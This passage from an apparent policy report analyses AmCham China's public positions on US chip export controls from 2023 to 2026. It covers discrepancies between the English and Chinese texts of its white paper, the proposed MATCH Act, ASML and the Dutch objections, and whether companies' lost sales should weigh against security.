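BIS tightened the chip and tool rules a year later and invited comments. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) is a formal reply to both sets of changes. AmCham China does not appear to have published one.

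AmCham China's *Member Briefing by BIS on Updated Export Control Rules* invited members to hear Steven Hammond, the export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing, explain the changes. According to AmCham China's *A New Chapter* (2023), the working group held three training sessions during the year, covering the foreign direct product rule, the advanced-chip rule and the controls on items for chip manufacturing. It also held monthly briefings that each drew about 40 people. The same issue of the magazine has a long analysis of the Biden–Xi summit that November, which reports Beijing's demand for looser export controls without endorsing it.

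The chamber may have shared its views privately. The group's plan for 2023 ranks advocacy as a medium priority and information for members as a high one, so a briefing would at least have fit its priorities. In April 2024 the chamber was repeating its 2023 recommendations that Washington avoid ineffective unilateral controls and hear Chinese companies before listing them, according to AP News' *Tensions between Beijing and Washington are the biggest worry for US companies* (2024). It offered no public assessment of what the new rules or the allied controls had changed.

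### Broader requests from 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the chamber's public documents have contained less technical argument and more general appeals for restraint. This is partly because the chamber does not make everything freely available. Its *Key Takeaways from the 26th Annual American Business in China White Paper* (2024) explains that members received the full text and everyone else had to buy it. The summaries and short lists of "policy priorities" show what the chamber emphasizes, but the full chapters may well still contain the technical argument.

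In its *2024 Policy Priorities* (2024), AmCham China accepted "the necessity of targeted export and investment controls" but wanted them "limited and narrow in scope". It placed this request under a heading about dialogue between the two governments. In its *2025 Policy Priorities* (2025), the chamber made limits on trade controls its first recommendation. It asked both governments to confine the controls to "only the most sensitive national security risks", and asked Washington in particular to avoid unnecessary harm to companies with integrated supply chains.

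The 2025 White Paper came out in April, as tariffs were rising rapidly. In its release, AmCham China (2025) asked both governments to limit export controls and tariffs to essential security interests. *Balancing Risk and Resilience* (AmCham China, 2025), the chamber's magazine feature on the White Paper, lists semiconductors and AI among the industries hit particularly hard and attributes this to conflicts between American and Chinese regulations. It adds that American companies do not want deregulation or special treatment.

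By 2026 the chamber was addressing the US and Chinese governments in almost identical terms. AmCham China's *2026 Policy Priorities* (2026) recognises that both "have the right to apply export controls", and asks them to aim the controls narrowly at "genuine national security priorities". In 2023, by contrast, the chamber had praised China for taking its complaint about the chip rules to the World Trade Organization instead of retaliating. Since then, China's controls on rare earths had given American companies a second licensing system to deal with.

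The newer wording is harder to apply, although it is easier to agree with. BIS could agree that controls should be narrow and serve genuine security needs, since it believes its own rules meet that standard, and China's Ministry of Commerce could agree too. The 2023 chapter at least offered a way to settle the disagreement, which was to find out whether the buyer can get the product elsewhere and drop the control if so. The terms "genuine", "essential" and "most sensitive" leave the decision with the officials who wrote the rules.

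The chamber's 2026 priorities also include two more practical requests: that both governments consider the cumulative effect of their trade measures on companies, and that they provide "timely guidance that supports long-term planning". The chamber says sudden policy changes have led American headquarters to lose confidence in China and postpone investment. Caixin's *U.S. Firms in China Face Rising Compliance Burdens, AmCham China Says* (2026) also lists high-tech export controls among the compliance burdens described in that year's White Paper, alongside customs, data privacy and competition law. Both governments could provide better guidance without changing any thresholds. It would not restore sales that the rules forbid, but it could lower the cost of obeying them, which was the most common complaint among affected members in the 2026 survey.

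## How supporters and critics of the controls used these arguments

AmCham China presents the same White Paper to the US and Chinese governments, which disagree about the chip rules, and it needs Beijing's licence to operate. The book prints English and Chinese on facing pages so that officials in each capital can read it in their own language, but in the 2023 chapter on export controls, the requests sometimes differ between the two languages.

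### One chapter in two languages

The English and Chinese versions differ most clearly in the request on military-civil fusion. AmCham China wrote of "actually unwinding" the concept in English, but only of dispelling American concerns about it in Chinese (澄清并在事实上消除美方对军民融合的顾虑). Beijing could meet the Chinese version of the request by explaining its policy well enough to reassure the Americans, without changing it.

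The gap between the two language versions is much smaller in the recommendations at the end. In both, the chamber asks Beijing to work with Washington and with companies to resolve military-civil fusion issues, and to help companies write compliance standards that keep exports in civilian use.

The two texts also differ in places where nobody stood to gain from the difference. In English, the chamber wants Washington to give more guidance to "listed entities", meaning companies on the Entity List. The Chinese term, 上市实体, means companies listed on a stock exchange. In English, the chamber complains that Chinese companies find it almost impossible to address American concerns and get off the list. In the Chinese sentence, they find it almost impossible to address the concerns and are eventually removed from the list for these reasons, which makes no sense. In English, the chamber has already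 commented on China's draft export-control regulations, while in Chinese it is still looking forward to doing so.

These look like translation mistakes and a missed update, so careless translation could plausibly explain the military-civil fusion passage too. But the mismatch on sanctions against Russia and Belarus has more political content. In the English version, the chamber asks both sides to minimise the effect on legitimate civilian trade, while in the Chinese version it asks them to avoid using the sanctions as far as possible. The texts alone don't show why any of these passages differ. Anyone who quotes the chapter on what China should do needs to check both versions.

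### Who has cited the chamber

Most of the documented citations come from journalists. AP News and Sun used the chamber's work to report worry about US-China tensions and its effect on investment. Caixin and the South China Morning Post used the 2026 White Paper to report compliance burdens and licensing delays.

The chamber is well placed to describe the mood and costs of American companies in China, which are the subject of these conclusions, but the conclusions do not address whether the chip controls hold back China's military or its AI industry.

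It is much harder to find a US official, a member of Congress, a chip company or a Chinese ministry relying on the chamber's work in public arguments about the chip controls. The surveys are poorly suited to such arguments because they do not separate American controls from Chinese ones. The chamber may have had more influence in its many meetings with officials, which leave little public record.

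In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction to export-control measures under discussion in Congress. The chamber had warned about supply chains in 2023, but most opponents of trade restrictions make the same warning, so the shared phrase is no evidence that Beijing took it from the chamber.

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency, reports the Dutch government and parliament's objections to one of the proposed American laws and does not mention the chamber. European readers probably give more weight to a complaint from an American ally than to one from companies that want to sell to China.

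### The MATCH Act

If unilateral controls fail, as the chamber argued, Washington can either drop them or get the other supplier countries to join. The chamber's 2023 recommendations are compatible with either option.

A bipartisan group in Congress sought to restrict the foreign sales through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill on chipmaking tools introduced in both houses on 2 April 2026. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) argues for the bill from almost the same premise as the chamber, that American controls are stricter than allied ones. It says allied companies are therefore "backfilling U.S. tools", or selling Chinese factories the machines that American companies may not. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly argues in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce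 MATCH Act* that American controls lose their purpose when foreign suppliers do not face the same rules. Neither passage mentions the chamber.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026), which backs the bill, explains why allies have not closed the gap themselves. Even governments that share the American worry do not want to be the first to give up the huge Chinese market. The bill tries to solve this with a common deadline and a threat:

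1. The Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers would have 150 days to match the American restrictions, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a campaign group.
2. The US government could allow more time through a national security waiver.
3. If an ally showed no progress by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to act alone. Senator Kim's office explains that it would do so by applying the foreign direct product rule to foreign tools with American software, technology or components.

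Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes a bill that would ban exports of deep ultraviolet lithography systems, which print circuit patterns on silicon, to anywhere in China. The bill would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted in the law itself. Lawmakers have since removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which carve circuits at very low temperatures. According to CNAS, factories in China that American or allied companies control could continue to do business.

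If the bill worked, Chinese factories would find it much harder to buy equivalent tools from other countries, which would answer half of the chamber's argument about foreign availability. But the chamber had also argued that China could already get many controlled products at home, and a deadline for the Netherlands or Japan would not change that.

ASML, the Dutch toolmaker with the most to lose, has used this weakness to argue against the controls. It says a forced cutoff would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). China had strong reasons to develop its own tools well before this bill, so the argument depends on how much faster it would do so without ASML's machines, spare parts and repairs. ASML has a financial interest in the matter, since China accounts for about 20 percent of its sales this year, according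 to the same report. ASML was also an active member of the chamber's working group.

The chamber had asked Washington to work with other governments, whereas the MATCH Act would have Washington give orders to foreign companies if diplomacy fails. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also finds that the bill's breadth and diplomatic method raise serious questions for European allies. The threat of such orders may well produce an agreement, but it could also leave Washington dependent on resentful allies for the inspections and intelligence that make controls work.

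The MATCH Act's fate is now tied to the annual defence authorisation bill, which funds the military and which Congress treats as must-pass. The House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By late November, Sjoerdsma's main priority was to get the MATCH Act removed from the defence bill. Xinhua reports that he warned parliament that the link had made the act much more likely to be adopted in the near term.

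A scandal had meanwhile strengthened supporters of the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes lawmakers from both parties then calling for tougher limits and pressing for at least four bills, including the MATCH Act. The scandal concerned Nvidia's AI chips, while the MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools, so it added political momentum to the bill but no evidence that the bill would work.

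In early December, while the MATCH Act was still a bill, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress to ask it to reconsider. On 4 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said that his cabinet would also send a letter, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

### How much business losses should count

Supporters of the controls can accept that American companies are losing billions and still want stricter rules. BIS justified the 2022 controls on military and human rights grounds. On that view, security justifies the lost sales, and a toolmaker's loss of a Chinese customer may even be a sign that the rule is working. This is a good answer to the chamber's figure for projected losses.

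Supporters also object that BIS, which decides on licences, belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports as well as restricting them. Those who want stricter controls argue that licensing officials should judge the security risk and leave companies to argue for their own interests. In November 2026, according to Reuters, a growing number of lawmakers criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies and over its oversight of Nvidia's exports. The MATCH Act would give the department less discretion, because Congress would name the five Chinese companies itself and officials would have to extend the controls if allies missed the deadline.

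The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues its rules, however, makes it US policy to use controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy. It also treats American companies' global competitiveness as part of the technological leadership that national security requires.

Officials also need companies' knowledge to judge whether a control works. A toolmaker that has just lost an order to a Japanese rival knows something about foreign availability that BIS may not, and that information is useful even to an official who gives no weight to the toolmaker's profits. The objection to officials speaking for business is therefore much stronger when they relay a plea about lost revenue than when they relay evidence that a buyer has another supplier.

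Business groups reply that revenue also matters for security, because it pays for the research behind the technological lead that the controls are meant to protect. Dutch members of parliament make a version of this argument against the MATCH Act, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

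The reply is somewhat persuasive for toolmakers, which have few other customers. But $9 billion is an upper limit on lost sales, and only part of any lost revenue would have gone into research. The machines would also have helped Chinese factories make better chips. To show that the bill weakens security, its opponents would need evidence beyond the sales figure that the research lost outside China matters more than the production China would gain.

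The bill's sponsors also argue on commercial grounds, saying it would level the playing field for American companies. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Baumgartner's office, Congressman Rich McCormick adds that aligned controls would strengthen American industry and keep chip jobs in the United States and among its partners. An American toolmaker would stop losing Chinese customers to ASML if neither company could sell to them. But it would not get those customers back, and it could lose more, because the bill would also restrict servicing and technical support at the Chinese facilities it targets. The company might end up with a larger share of a smaller market and less money for research than it has now.
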